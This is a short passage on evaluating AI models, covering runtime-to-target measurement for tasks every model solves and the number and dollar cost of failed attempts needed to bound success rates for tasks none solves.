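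For tasks that every model solves, Hansen and colleagues recommend measuring the runtime to a final target. Expected runtime is easy to estimate for these tasks, and it can still distinguish between two models that always succeed if one needs ten times as many tokens.

For tasks that no model solves, the evaluator can decide beforehand how low the upper bound on the success rate needs to be and work out the cost. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 failures, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. At $10 per attempt, that is about $600, $3,000 and $30,000 for each task.
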